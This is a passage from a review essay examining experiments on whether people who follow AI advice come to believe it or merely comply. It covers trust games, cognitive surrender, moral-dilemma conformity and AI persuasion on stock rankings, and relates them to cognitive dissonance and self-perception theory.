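The contextual information is therefore the partner's record. Suppose the first player has 10 euros. If she hands them over, the partner holds 30 euros and either returns half or keeps everything, so she gets back 15 euros or nothing. She gains money on average only if the partner returns half in more than two thirds of rounds (15 × 2/3 = 10). If the partner has mostly kept everything in earlier rounds, advice to hand over the money contradicts the record.

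Under these rules, a player loses her 10 euros if wrong advice leads her to trust a partner who keeps everything. If wrong advice leads her to keep the money when the partner would have returned half, she misses a gain of 5 euros and the partner misses three times as much, 15 euros.

Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it, that is, to follow it even when it contradicted the contextual information and their own assessment. This often resulted in inefficient outcomes for them and undesired effects on third parties.

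This experiment comes closer than Liel and Zalmanson's to showing people acting against a judgement they had made. The 2023 plan was to identify counterintuitive advice by asking participants for their own intuitions and by observing what a control group did with the same partner histories and no advice. The claim that people went against their own assessment depends on each participant's self-report, because the control group shows only what most people would have chosen.

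However, a player who would rather keep the money but follows advice to hand it over may well be deferring while unsure, rather than privately disagreeing. She can't know in advance what her partner will do, so her own assessment may be little more than a leaning. She also gets this advice only once, so she has no experience of how good it is. Whether she should follow it depends on how her accuracy compares with the adviser's, and she knows neither. Schreck and colleagues treat this lack of experience as a reason to expect people to reject very counterintuitive advice, but participants may already have had impressions of ChatGPT from outside the experiment.

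Voorter's bachelor's thesis, *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), repeated the comparison between sources on a small scale, using a simplified version of the game. Its 71 participants, nearly all aged 18 to 24, each made 16 decisions with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT and 16 with advice that supposedly came from another participant. They followed both about equally often. This is weak evidence against an effect of the AI label, because the sample fell short of the 104 people Voorter had calculated he needed, and participants saw a summary of the opponent's last three moves instead of interacting with anyone. The result also doesn't bear on whether people follow AI advice against their own assessment, since they could do so just as often when the advice comes from a person.

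### Taking an answer before forming one

People often ask a chatbot before they have worked out an answer themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the result "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their three preregistered experiments used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily and the right one takes some thought. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

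In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a university laboratory. A chatbot was available next to each question for 238 of them, and the other 121 had no AI. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the chatbot, GPT-4o, give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong answer on others, each with a short rationale.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. People without access to AI answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0 per cent correctly when the chatbot was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty.

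Most of the 79.8 per cent probably isn't yielding, though it looks like far more yielding than Liel and Zalmanson observed. The faulty chatbot gave the answer that people tend to give anyway, and people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong. Access to the faulty version lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all questions. If access made no difference when participants left the chat closed, the whole drop came from the 52.8 per cent of questions on which they opened it, where accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3/0.528). Participants adopted about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they got from the chatbot, but by this rough calculation only about 27 of those, on balance, replaced an answer that would have been right.

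Participants may also never have had those 27 right answers in mind. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for an answer before the participant opened the chat, so some people may have been able to solve the problem but never tried, as the theory of cognitive surrender predicts. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, however, they counted it as surrender whenever a participant consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer. Participants did so in 73.2 per cent of the cases where they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. That includes anyone who worked through the problem, arrived at 10 cents, and then found that the chatbot agreed.

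Participants' confidence also suggests that few of them followed the chatbot without believing it, since doing so should have made them less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every question, people were more confident with access to the chatbot (82.2 against 77.5 per cent), and about equally confident whether it was accurate or faulty. These averages include questions on which participants ignored the chatbot, so a small group who followed it reluctantly might not show up in them, but a large group would.

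In the second experiment, with 485 participants, a limit of 30 seconds per question worsened overall performance but barely changed how often people followed wrong advice (72.3 per cent with the limit, 74.6 per cent without). In the third, with 450 participants, about half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of the chatbot.

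Shaw and Nave gave participants incentives and feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Feedback may have mattered a good deal, because it let participants find out that the chatbot made mistakes. However, the accuracy figures show no sign that the faulty chatbot did less damage to people who received both. On a single question, these people were right 64.2 per cent of the time without the chatbot and 45.5 per cent with access to a faulty one, a gap of about 19 points. In the control group, the gap was about 12 points (42.4 against 30.7). The difference between these gaps could easily be chance. People with incentives and feedback overrode the faulty chatbot more often, but they also would have got more answers right without it.

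### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who realises that she doesn't know an answer has made a judgement about her own knowledge, even though she has no contrary answer to defend. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects that judgement in five online experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the AI would make something up. The AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of the questions wrong. Participants could query it live in the first experiment, and in the other four they saw its recorded answers.

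People without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions in the first experiment and 44 per cent in its replication, while people who could ask the AI declined 6 and 3 per cent. The third study, with 843 people, paid half of the participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two, assuming that Marcoccia and colleagues counted right answers out of all six questions.

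| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With no money at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. The share of "I don't know" answers fell by 30 points and the share of right answers by 17, so on balance most of the additional errors came from people who would otherwise have given no answer. Marcoccia and colleagues emphasise the drop in right answers, and conclude that people gave up answers that they "knew, or could have reached". The experiment doesn't show whether people already knew those answers or only could have reached them, because nobody recorded an answer before the advice.

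Putting money at stake made people ask for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27) and answer "I don't know" somewhat more often. Under the payment rule, participants with access to the AI would still have lost about 36 cents on average, compared with about 3 cents for those without it. The results hardly changed in the last experiment, in which the advice appeared automatically next to each question. With no money at stake, people who saw this advice without asking for it answered "I don't know" 1 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without AI.

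Whether it is sensible to delegate to a tool depends on what people know when they delegate. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But nobody had told the participants that the experimenters had picked questions the model would fail, and they may well have believed from past experience that chatbots are good at film trivia. Three newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone who has no idea what colour the turtle is, and who expects a chatbot to be right more often than not, does well to take its answer.

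People's increased confidence is harder to defend. In the second study, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale when AI was available and no money was at stake. This makes it unlikely that many participants were merely complying. They seem to have believed the answers, at least for the moment. They could not see the mistakes the way a crowd-worker can see that an image is mislabelled, so the experiment shows how readily people accept an AI's answer when they lack the knowledge themselves. It provides much less evidence about what they do when the answer contradicts something they already believe.

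### When one's own view has just failed

People can also lose faith in their own view shortly before the AI contradicts it. In *Sensemaking and AI*, Di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) studied unexpected AI suggestions that came without an explanation. They assume that people interpret a task through "frames", which include expectations about what leads to what. While a frame seems to work, people tend to ignore conflicting suggestions or interpret them to fit. When it unexpectedly fails, they look for something else to rely on.

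In the first of three experiments by di Prisco and Dello Russo, participants whose own frame had unexpectedly failed were more likely to accept AI suggestions blindly and also more likely to put effort into explaining them. In the second experiment, participants thought aloud while they worked. Some stopped working on the original problem to work out why the AI might be right, and they neglected other available clues. The researchers call this "problematization pivoting". The third experiment added evidence that this pivoting can harm performance when the suggestion is wrong.

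This is nearly the opposite of cognitive surrender, because the person thinks hard and may take longer over the task, but she can reach the same answer. Suppose the grant reviewer learns in the morning that a project she had rated highly was a fraud. In the afternoon the tool flags line 23, another application she liked, without giving a reason. She may spend ten minutes searching the file for the problem she assumes the tool detected, and find a budget line that looks odd enough. She had a contrary judgement, but she had lost much of her confidence in it before the tool flagged the application, and she may no longer hold it by the time she rejects the application.

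## Whether people come to agree with the AI or only go along with it

The reviewer who searches the file until she finds an odd budget line ends up agreeing with the tool, even if her reasons are poor. Another reviewer might reject the same application while still thinking it deserved the money. One way to tell these cases apart is to have people answer aloud and then again on paper.

### Spoken and written answers to moral dilemmas

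*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 165 people. Each participant judged 18 "trolley problem" dilemmas, in which someone can typically save several people by sacrificing one. On 12 of them, the source of influence gave an answer chosen to go against the usual moral view.

About a quarter of the participants, the control group, answered without hearing anyone else. Another quarter joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same scripted answers, as in Asch's experiment. The rest believed they were hearing an autonomous AI system, but a confederate was playing recordings of a robotic voice. Half of these people heard only the AI's answer, and the other half also heard a sentence or two of justification, for example that one option saved more lives. Everyone except the control group answered aloud and then entered an answer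 on an individual form.

| Source of influence | Spoken and written answers differed | Conformity index (lower = more conformity, according to the paper) | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 56.15% | 1.12 | 276 |
| AI with reasons | 2.6% | 1.23 | 279 |
| AI without reasons | 0.8% | 1.56 | 247 |

The figure for the human majority is good evidence of compliance, because people agreed with the group aloud and then withdrew that agreement on paper. The figure is surprisingly high, well above the error rate among Asch's students, and the paper doesn't explain how different two answers had to be to count as a mismatch. It describes the decisions as yes-or-no choices, but the questionnaire in its appendix has a five-point scale. Still, the counting rule alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the human group and the AI groups.

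Venerina and colleagues conclude from the low figure for the AI with reasons that these participants "genuinely updated their moral judgements", but this is much harder to establish.

The written answer was clearly more private than the spoken one only in the human group. Those participants said one thing to six people and wrote another where the six couldn't see it. Participants in the AI groups spoke to a machine, and the researchers could learn both answers. Any pressure they felt to follow the AI, or to seem reasonable to the researchers, applied about equally to both. The low mismatch rate therefore suggests that they weren't performing for other people, but it doesn't show what they believed.

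People also wrote their answers after giving them aloud, so someone who had just said it is acceptable to push a man off a bridge may have written the same thing to be consistent. The desire to be consistent can't be very strong, because people in the human group often contradicted themselves. But they had more reason to take back their spoken answers than people who had spoken only to a machine.

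More seriously, nobody recorded what the participants thought before they heard the AI. A person who said and wrote the AI's answer may have already held that view. The control group can't rule this out for any one person, because it shows only how people answer on average.

A mismatch rate can be low because people rarely accepted the AI's answers in the first place. The group that heard the AI without reasons had the lowest rate of all, but the researchers report that these participants mostly kept to their own opinions, so they had little to take back on the form. For the same reason, the 2.6 per cent in the other AI group should be measured against the cases in which people switched to the AI's answer aloud. If they switched in 10 per cent of cases, and all the mismatches came from those cases, they took back about a quarter of their switches. If they switched in 50 per cent of cases,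 they took back about a twentieth. Without initial judgements, there is no way to tell which is closer.

The conformity index doesn't resolve this. It is the average distance between participants' answers and "predicted" answers, which the paper derives from the control group. Taken literally, a low score would mean that participants answered like people whom nobody had influenced, which is the opposite of conformity. The researchers' reading makes sense only if the predicted answers were the ones the confederates and the AI gave. The researchers also don't specify whether they scored the spoken or the written answers. If they scored the written ones, the human majority changed people's written answers about as much as the AI with reasons did, and "compliance" would be too simple a description of that group as well.

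If their reading is right, adding reasons made the AI considerably more influential, by 0.31 on the index. The further claim that an AI with reasons matches a human majority rests on a difference of 0.11 that was not statistically significant. The standard error was 0.15, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.19 to 0.40, a range that includes the 0.31 difference between the AIs with and without reasons.

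Venerina and colleagues had expected the conflict to affect people's mood and workload. Questionnaires before and after the task showed positive mood falling and negative mood rising in all four groups, including the control group, with no detectable difference between them. Workload scores didn't differ reliably between the three influenced groups either. A general questionnaire given after 18 stories about people dying is probably not sensitive enough to detect this kind of tension. The human group scored much the same as the AI groups, although its members had contradicted themselves in over half of their answers and some of them told interviewers about pressure, anxiety and fear of being judged. The scores are therefore weak evidence that people in the AI groups agreed with the AI and felt no conflict.

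### Moving towards advice while rating it lower

In the stock-ranking experiment from *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 American adults with some investing experience ranked three anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. They then discussed the choice with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked the companies again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking. No real money was at stake, and there was no correct answer because the researchers had picked companies for which several rankings were defensible.

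After the conversation, 113 participants (47.1 per cent) changed their ranking. Only one of the 240 ended up farther from the AI's ranking than before. If people had simply reconsidered on their own, many more should have moved away from the AI's ranking.

The researchers measured the initial disagreement by adding up how many places each company would have to move to turn one ranking into the other. With three companies, the total is 0 if the rankings are identical, 2 if two adjacent companies are swapped, and 4 otherwise. Before the conversation, the total was 0 for 35 people, 2 for 92 and 4 for 113.

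People who began farther from the AI's ranking moved more towards it (a correlation of .40), but also rated it as less correct afterwards (−.23). The paper describes them as "shifting toward a recommendation even while judging it less correct", which sounds like going along with the AI while privately disagreeing.

The two correlations don't show this, because they compare people who started at different distances from the AI's ranking, and the people who moved may not be the ones who gave low ratings. Suppose ten people agree with the AI from the start, so they can't move closer, and they all rate its ranking 6 out of 7. Another ten start at distance 4. Five of them are persuaded, adopt the AI's ranking and rate it 6, while the other five are unconvinced, keep their own ranking and rate the AI's 4. On average, the group that started farther away moved more (2 against 0) and gave lower ratings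 (5 against 6), which produces both correlations. Yet all the low ratings came from people who kept their own ranking, so nobody went along with the AI without agreeing.

Even people who initially disagreed most with the AI's ranking tended to rate it as fairly correct. The average rating was about 5.4 on the seven-point scale, and it fell by about 0.21 for each unit of initial distance. By this estimate, people who began at the maximum distance gave the ranking about 5.1 on average, compared with about 6.0 for those who had agreed with it from the start. Some of those who began at the maximum distance may well have adopted a ranking that they thought was wrong, but the average gives no reason to think that this was typical. Testing this would require separate ratings for the people who moved and those who didn't. The published analysis relates starting distance to both movement and ratings,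 but doesn't relate movement to ratings.

The researchers recognise another weakness in the correlation with movement. Even if everyone were equally willing to yield, people who started farther away would move more because they had more room to do so. Someone at distance 4 can move four units closer, while someone at distance 0 can't move closer at all.

To correct for this, the researchers divided each person's movement by the distance available, which is the weight of advice applied to rankings. They left out the 35 people who had started with the AI's ranking. People at distance 2 closed .50 of the gap on average and people at distance 4 closed .45, a difference that was not reliable. In a Bayesian comparison, the data were about five times more likely if the true averages were equal than if they differed. So people who disagreed more with the AI were about as willing to yield as people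 who disagreed less, and they moved further because they started further away.

The correction seems sound and removes most of the paradox, because the corrected result no longer suggests that disagreement made people more likely to give way. But it concerns only whether people moved towards the AI's answer, so it can't show whether those who gave way came to think the AI was right.

Another part of the experiment provides better evidence on that question because it randomly assigned half of the participants to an AI that tied its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values. Of these people, 59.2 per cent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent of the others. They also reported feeling more influenced (5.20 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale). But the two halves gave the AI's ranking almost the same average rating for correctness (5.42 and 5.38). If the personal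 arguments had worked by convincing people, one would expect the personalised half to give a higher rating.

This is suggestive, but the average could mask a rise among some participants. The equivalence test rules out a difference in the correctness rating of more than about 0.55 points. The personal arguments produced additional changes in 24 per cent of participants. If only those people had become more convinced, each could have raised their rating by more than two points (0.55/0.24) without the average leaving that range. When several options are defensible, people may also switch because the AI's ranking suits them better, without thinking it is more "correct" than the one they gave up.

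Some of the 113 were probably only going along with the AI, some had changed their minds, and others perhaps had no preference between two reasonable rankings. A belief rating for the first answer would have helped separate these groups.

### Whether the AI exerts social pressure

If people often comply with an AI without believing it, something must be discouraging them from disagreeing. Liel and Zalmanson suggest normative pressure. Two 2026 experiments relevant to this explanation compared human and AI advisers, and reached opposite results about which kind of adviser people follow more.

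Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, asked 60 online workers to play an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. In each of 52 cases, participants saw a symptom and the opinions of one to three hypothetical "clinicians", some human and some AI. The instructions described the symptom and every adviser as 66.7 per cent accurate. Because these accuracies are known, one can use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how confident a participant should be, and can also estimate how much weight people actually gave each source. A weight of 1 means treating a source as exactly as informative as its stated accuracy implies.

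Participants gave a weight of 1.41 to the symptom, 1.00 to human advice and 0.87 to AI advice. Suppose that both diagnoses are equally likely at first. A single piece of evidence with an accuracy of two thirds should then make the odds 2 to 1, a probability of 66.7 per cent. With a weight of 0.87, the odds are 2^0.87 to 1, or about 64.6 per cent. With a weight of 1.41, the probability is about 72.7 per cent. In this example, people underrate the AI's advice by about two percentage points and overrate the symptom, the only evidence they received directly, by about six.

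Zhong and colleagues interpret the extra weight on human advice as normative influence, since it can't reflect a difference in stated accuracy. That label seems too strong, because nobody in the experiment could disapprove of a participant who ignored a fictional clinician. Participants may not have believed that the AI was as accurate as they were told, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that some may have seen human advice as more valid.

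In a second experiment with 50 people, the stated accuracy varied between the human and AI advisers. The difference in weight disappeared, and participants gave both kinds of advice a weight of about 0.30. The researchers suggest that explicit accuracy figures may leave less room for social considerations. But participants chose the likelier disease only 68 per cent of the time when the evidence made it 99 per cent certain, the same share as when the evidence barely favoured it. The display may have confused many of them, and that confusion would easily hide a difference of two percentage points.

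*Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026) found that people conformed more to AI than to other people. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 354 adults in South Korea made eight judgements about pictures, such as the number of blue shapes, the length of someone's arm or the pace of an artwork. After each first answer, they saw four opinions and could revise it. The opinions were the same for everyone and none came from a real model, but the researchers attributed them either to people with common Korean names or to well-known AI services.

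The index of conformity compares how far a participant was from the average opinion before and after:

conformity = (distance before − distance after) ÷ (distance before + distance after)

A participant who starts 3 points away and ends 1 point away scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. People scored about 0.05 higher when the opinions had AI names, so the effect was small. In an exploratory breakdown, the effect was reliable only for counting shapes.

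The researchers also asked participants how often others ignored or excluded them. Participants who reported more exclusion conformed less to the AI, and exclusion was unrelated to conformity to the human opinions. Excluded people might be expected to conform more, since people often conform in order to belong. Lee and colleagues tentatively conclude that people treat AI as a source of information more than as a social partner. That is plausible, but the expected effect of exclusion was missing for human opinions too, possibly because a name and an icon are too little to make anyone feel that they could belong. An experiment that did not detect a social motive for conforming to people is not a strong test of whether one exists for conforming to AI. Exclusion was also a self-reported trait, and excluded people may distrust AI services for unrelated reasons.

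The two studies may have reached opposite results because Zhong and colleagues told participants that human and AI advisers were equally accurate, while Lee and colleagues let people form their own assumptions. Participants gave the AI slightly less weight than humans in Zhong and colleagues' study and more in Lee and colleagues', mainly on a counting task, where one would expect a machine to do well. If this explanation is right, the extra deference to AI is mostly informational influence, and it disappears when people have no reason to think the machine knows better. But the studies differ in many other ways, and in Lee and colleagues' data the AI kept its advantage even after they adjusted for how credible people rated each opinion. Lee and colleagues also say that their design can't separate conformity from ordinary advice-taking.

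Neither result supports the idea that an AI has more social influence than a person, and the moral-dilemma experiment also counts against it. One participant who had heard the AI's view without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." But Liel and Zalmanson's claim is about the discomfort of disagreeing with an AI that people regard as legitimate. Neither study of human and AI advisers measured that discomfort or gave the AI institutional backing. The grant reviewer's supervisor and the override form put pressure on her that a hypothetical clinician or a company logo next to a number can't reproduce.

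### Whether people weigh the AI's reasons

People can sincerely come to agree with an AI without evaluating its argument. A person may follow the argument and find it good, or may take the fact that the AI gave an argument as evidence that it is reliable. Both are private acceptance, but the person would reject a bad argument only in the first case.

In the moral-dilemma experiment, the two versions of the AI gave the same answers, and participants were randomly assigned to one version. If the index measures what the researchers think it does, the added justification made the difference. The interviews contain both explanations of how it did so, since one participant responded to a reason and another to the AI's supposed expertise. The first had considered an act categorically wrong until the AI pointed out that everyone involved had been in the same position, which made the case seem ambiguous.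 The second thought the AI had the fundamental principles built in, and agreed that it knew more about morality than the participant did. A third version of the AI, with equally long justifications unrelated to the dilemma, would show how much of the effect comes from the content.

The stock experiment gives more reason to doubt that people were responding to the quality of the case. The AI argued for each of the six rankings equally often, using the same company data and the same sequence of steps. It opened by stressing either the strengths of a company that the participant had ranked lower than it did or the main risk of the participant's favourite. Later, it conceded a strength of the runner-up before defending its first choice. On average, people moved towards whichever ranking the AI was defending. Each person may have weighed the arguments conscientiously, but the AI would have argued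 for the reverse ranking just as readily if the researchers had assigned it, and presumably with some success.

Adding personal details moved more people without adding any evidence about the companies. Some of those details were relevant to the choice, since a person close to retirement has reason to prefer a steady company over a speculative one. But the AI had instructions to tie every reply to a fact about the participant's life, such as where they lived or what they did for work, and these can't all have been good reasons to prefer one drug manufacturer to another.

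People who knew less about investing seemed easier to influence. Participants who rated themselves as beginners or intermediates felt more influenced than the advanced investors and experts did, and their confidence in their ranking rose by 8.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.0 points for the others. More of them also changed their ranking (52.0 against 38.6 per cent), although this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It is reasonable for people who know less to give an adviser more weight, but they are also less able to notice what the adviser has left out, and in this study their confidence rose more.

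*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) examined this reassurance in two preregistered experiments on planning events such as a camping trip or an office recruitment day. In the first, in early 2024, 200 American participants could ask for an AI's plan while writing their own. The researchers had generated the plans beforehand with GPT-4, so everyone who asked saw the same output, and had deleted an important step from each plan to see whether people would notice. In the second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive the advice or not.

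Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The second experiment assigned people at random, so this can't be explained by confident people being keener to ask. Those who obtained or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, probably because the AI's text was so long, but they didn't check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

These experiments don't show anyone abandoning a judgement, because nobody wrote a plan before seeing the AI's, and an omission is harder to spot than a false statement. They matter here because researchers often treat confidence as a sign of whether people believe what they have adopted. It may be a fair sign, as it seemed to be among Marcoccia and colleagues' participants, but Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest that people can become confident without examining the advice closely. If the grant reviewer reads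 the tool's explanation and then feels sure that line 23 deserves rejection, she probably isn't just going along with the tool, but someone would still have to ask her what she found in the budget to learn how closely she had checked it.

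## What cognitive dissonance theory predicts, and how well it holds up

A reviewer can also reject line 23 while she still thinks the application is good, and within a week become sure that it deserved rejection. The best-known explanation of how an act could change a belief this way is cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957.

### The theory and the one-dollar lie

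Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, set out the reasoning for someone who privately believes X but has publicly said "not X". What she knows about her belief doesn't fit with what she knows about her statement, so the two are dissonant. Her reasons for making the statement, such as a reward or a threat, do fit with having made it, so they are consonant. If D is the sum of the dissonances and C is the sum of the consonances, the total amount of dissonance depends on

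D ÷ (D + C)

D and C have no established units, but invented numbers can show how the formula behaves. Suppose D is 6 because the reviewer has a good opinion of the application. If she followed the tool only to avoid filling in a short form, C might be 2, which gives 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. If her supervisor had threatened to dismiss anyone who overrode the tool, C might be 18, which gives 6/(6 + 18) = 0.25.

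Dissonance is uncomfortable, and a reviewer can reduce it by changing her belief to match what she did. The theory therefore predicts that beliefs change most when the pressure was only just strong enough to produce the act. If a foundation threatens its reviewers, it should get a lot of compliance but little private acceptance. A nudge should change more minds among those who comply.

Kelman's comic-book experiment had already suggested this. Festinger and Carlsmith thought it inconclusive because some pupils never made the statement they disagreed with, and more pupils made it when the reward was larger, so the groups were no longer comparable. They wanted a situation in which nearly everyone would comply.

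Seventy-one male students at Stanford spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools, and another half hour giving 48 pegs quarter turns. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually a student working for the experimenters, that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Afterwards, an interviewer asked all the students to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). The interviewer supposedly worked on a separate survey, and didn't know what anyone had been paid.

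The control group averaged −0.45. Students who received $20 averaged −0.05, which was not reliably different from the control group. Students who received $1 averaged +1.35, which was reliably higher than both other groups.

Festinger and Carlsmith also checked whether the $1 group had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. They had secretly recorded the conversations, and raters who didn't know how much each participant was paid scored the $20 group slightly higher on all five measures of content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject.

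The exclusions are a weaker point. Each group in the analysis had 20 students, after the experimenters dropped 7 from the $1 group and 4 from the $20 group. Some had guessed the purpose. Others had refused the money or told the woman the truth, and one had demanded her phone number so he could explain things later. These students seem the least likely to decide that the pegs were fun. If all 11 had given the control group's average rating, including them would have reduced the gap between the two paid groups from 1.4 points to about 1.0.

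### Choice, consequences and responsibility

Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. In the usual procedure, which psychologists call induced compliance, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter either reminds them that they are free to refuse or just tells them to start. Students who are simply told to start can attribute the essay to the instruction, so they should have little dissonance to reduce.

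Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio proposed stricter conditions for dissonance in 1984, requiring that a person feel responsible for a bad consequence she could have foreseen. Other theorists, including Eddie Harmon-Jones, treat the inconsistency itself as central and choice as less important.

The versions make different predictions about the grant reviewer. On the stricter version, she has no reason to change her opinion of the application if the foundation's rules oblige her to sign whatever the tool recommends, because she didn't choose to reject it. She also has little reason to change her opinion if a committee will re-read every rejected application, because signing does no harm. On the version where inconsistency alone causes discomfort, she should feel some in both cases.

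All versions of the theory require the reviewer to hold a belief that conflicts with what she is doing, and to connect the two. The theory therefore applies mainly when she privately disagrees with the tool. A reviewer who confirms the whole list without noticing line 23 has nothing to reconcile, and neither does one who found a real fault in the budget before rejecting the application. A reviewer who defers because she is unsure has much less to reconcile than one who thinks the tool is wrong.

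### What a user can do about the conflict

That reviewer judges the application good but rejects it, although she could have overridden the tool. Having to fill in a form seems a poor excuse for denying someone a grant, so the conflict between her judgement and her decision bothers her. She then looks for something to change, and she has several options.

| Route | What she tells herself | What a researcher would observe |
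|---|---|---|
| Reverse the decision | "I should have funded it" | She reopens the file, and her rating of the application stays high |
| Change the belief | "It was a weak application" | Her private rating of it falls, and stays low if she learns that the tool had malfunctioned that day |
| Trivialise the matter | "It's one small grant" | She still rates the application highly, but rates the decision as less important than before |
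| Credit the AI with superior knowledge | "It must have seen something" | Her estimate of the tool's accuracy rises, she can't name a fault in the file, and her first opinion returns if she learns of a malfunction |
| Assign the AI responsibility | "The tool rejected it" | She still thinks the application good and the decision important, but gives the tool most of the responsibility when asked to divide it |

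A reviewer may do several of these at once, so a researcher has to ask about all of them. A researcher who measured only the reviewer's opinion of the application would find no change in three of the five cases (reversal, trivialising and shifting responsibility) and might conclude that the reviewer had felt no conflict.

Crediting the AI is the hardest way of reducing dissonance to identify because it looks like ordinary informational influence. A person who thinks "it must have seen something" before she decides is using the recommendation as evidence. Dissonance theory says that following the recommendation gives her a further motive to think so afterwards. To separate the two effects, a researcher could show two groups the same recommendation to reject and let only one group make the decision. If those who signed the rejection come to think more highly of the tool than those who only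 read the recommendation, making the decision has contributed to their opinion.

Festinger and Carlsmith asked students to rate the experiment's scientific importance. They reasoned that a student could also reduce his dissonance by deciding that the experiment was important, since that would give him a better reason for having lied. The $1 group did rate its importance higher than the $20 group, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = .08).

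Researchers also need to measure the discomfort by asking about this particular conflict. In the moral-dilemma experiment, general questionnaires on mood and workload showed no differences between the groups, even where people constantly contradicted themselves.

The theory is hard to refute because it allows so many ways to reduce dissonance. If reviewers don't change their opinion of the application, a defender can say that they must have trivialised the matter. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, warn that such after-the-fact explanations risk making the theory unfalsifiable. An experiment with AI advice avoids this problem only if the researchers say in advance how they expect participants to reduce dissonance, and why the other ways are unavailable.

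### Attitude change without discomfort

Daryl Bem proposed a simpler explanation that doesn't require discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often infer their own attitudes from what they do and the circumstances, much as an observer would. An observer who sees a student praise a dull task for $20 concludes that he did it for the money. If the student got only $1, the observer might conclude that he quite liked the task. Bem thought the student reasons about himself in the same way.

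Dissonance theory is easy to confuse with Bem's self-perception theory. *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Selinger and Tapp, 2018) explains the dissonance interpretation with an imagined student who reasons that he isn't stupid enough to lie for a dollar, so he must have meant what he said. The student is inferring his attitude from his behaviour, so the example could also illustrate Bem's theory.

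Self-perception seems most plausible when the user of an AI tool had only a vague initial judgement. A reviewer who barely remembers an application infers from having rejected it without protest that she had a low opinion of it. This is less plausible for a reviewer who wrote "excellent, fund this" in the margin that morning, because her note is better evidence of her opinion than her click to reject the application.

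In 1974, Zanna and Cooper tested whether discomfort matters by giving people something else to blame for it, a pill that supposedly made them tense. If tension from the essay drives the change of attitude, people who blame the pill should have no need to change. On Bem's account, the pill should make no difference. Dissonance researchers cite the result in their favour, but by Sleegers and colleagues' count it comes from 70 people in seven conditions.

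The ratings from the classic experiments don't show which theory is right, because the theories predict much the same ratings. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation from Google DeepMind. Characters played by a language model (Gemma 2) followed step-by-step instructions based on Festinger's theory, Bem's theory or a third by Elliot Aronson, which limits dissonance to threats to one's self-image. All three kinds of character reproduced the expected pattern in the boring-task experiment and two others. This isn't evidence for any of the theories, because the researchers adjusted the set-up by hand until the patterns appeared, and no people took part. But it does suggest that each theory leaves a lot unspecified. In early versions, for example, having every character wait in a café before the experiment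 was enough to cause unintended dissonance.

### The 2024 replication of induced compliance

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of the theory to date. The study involved 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, and it did not use AI. It was modelled on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten students per condition and reported a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations.

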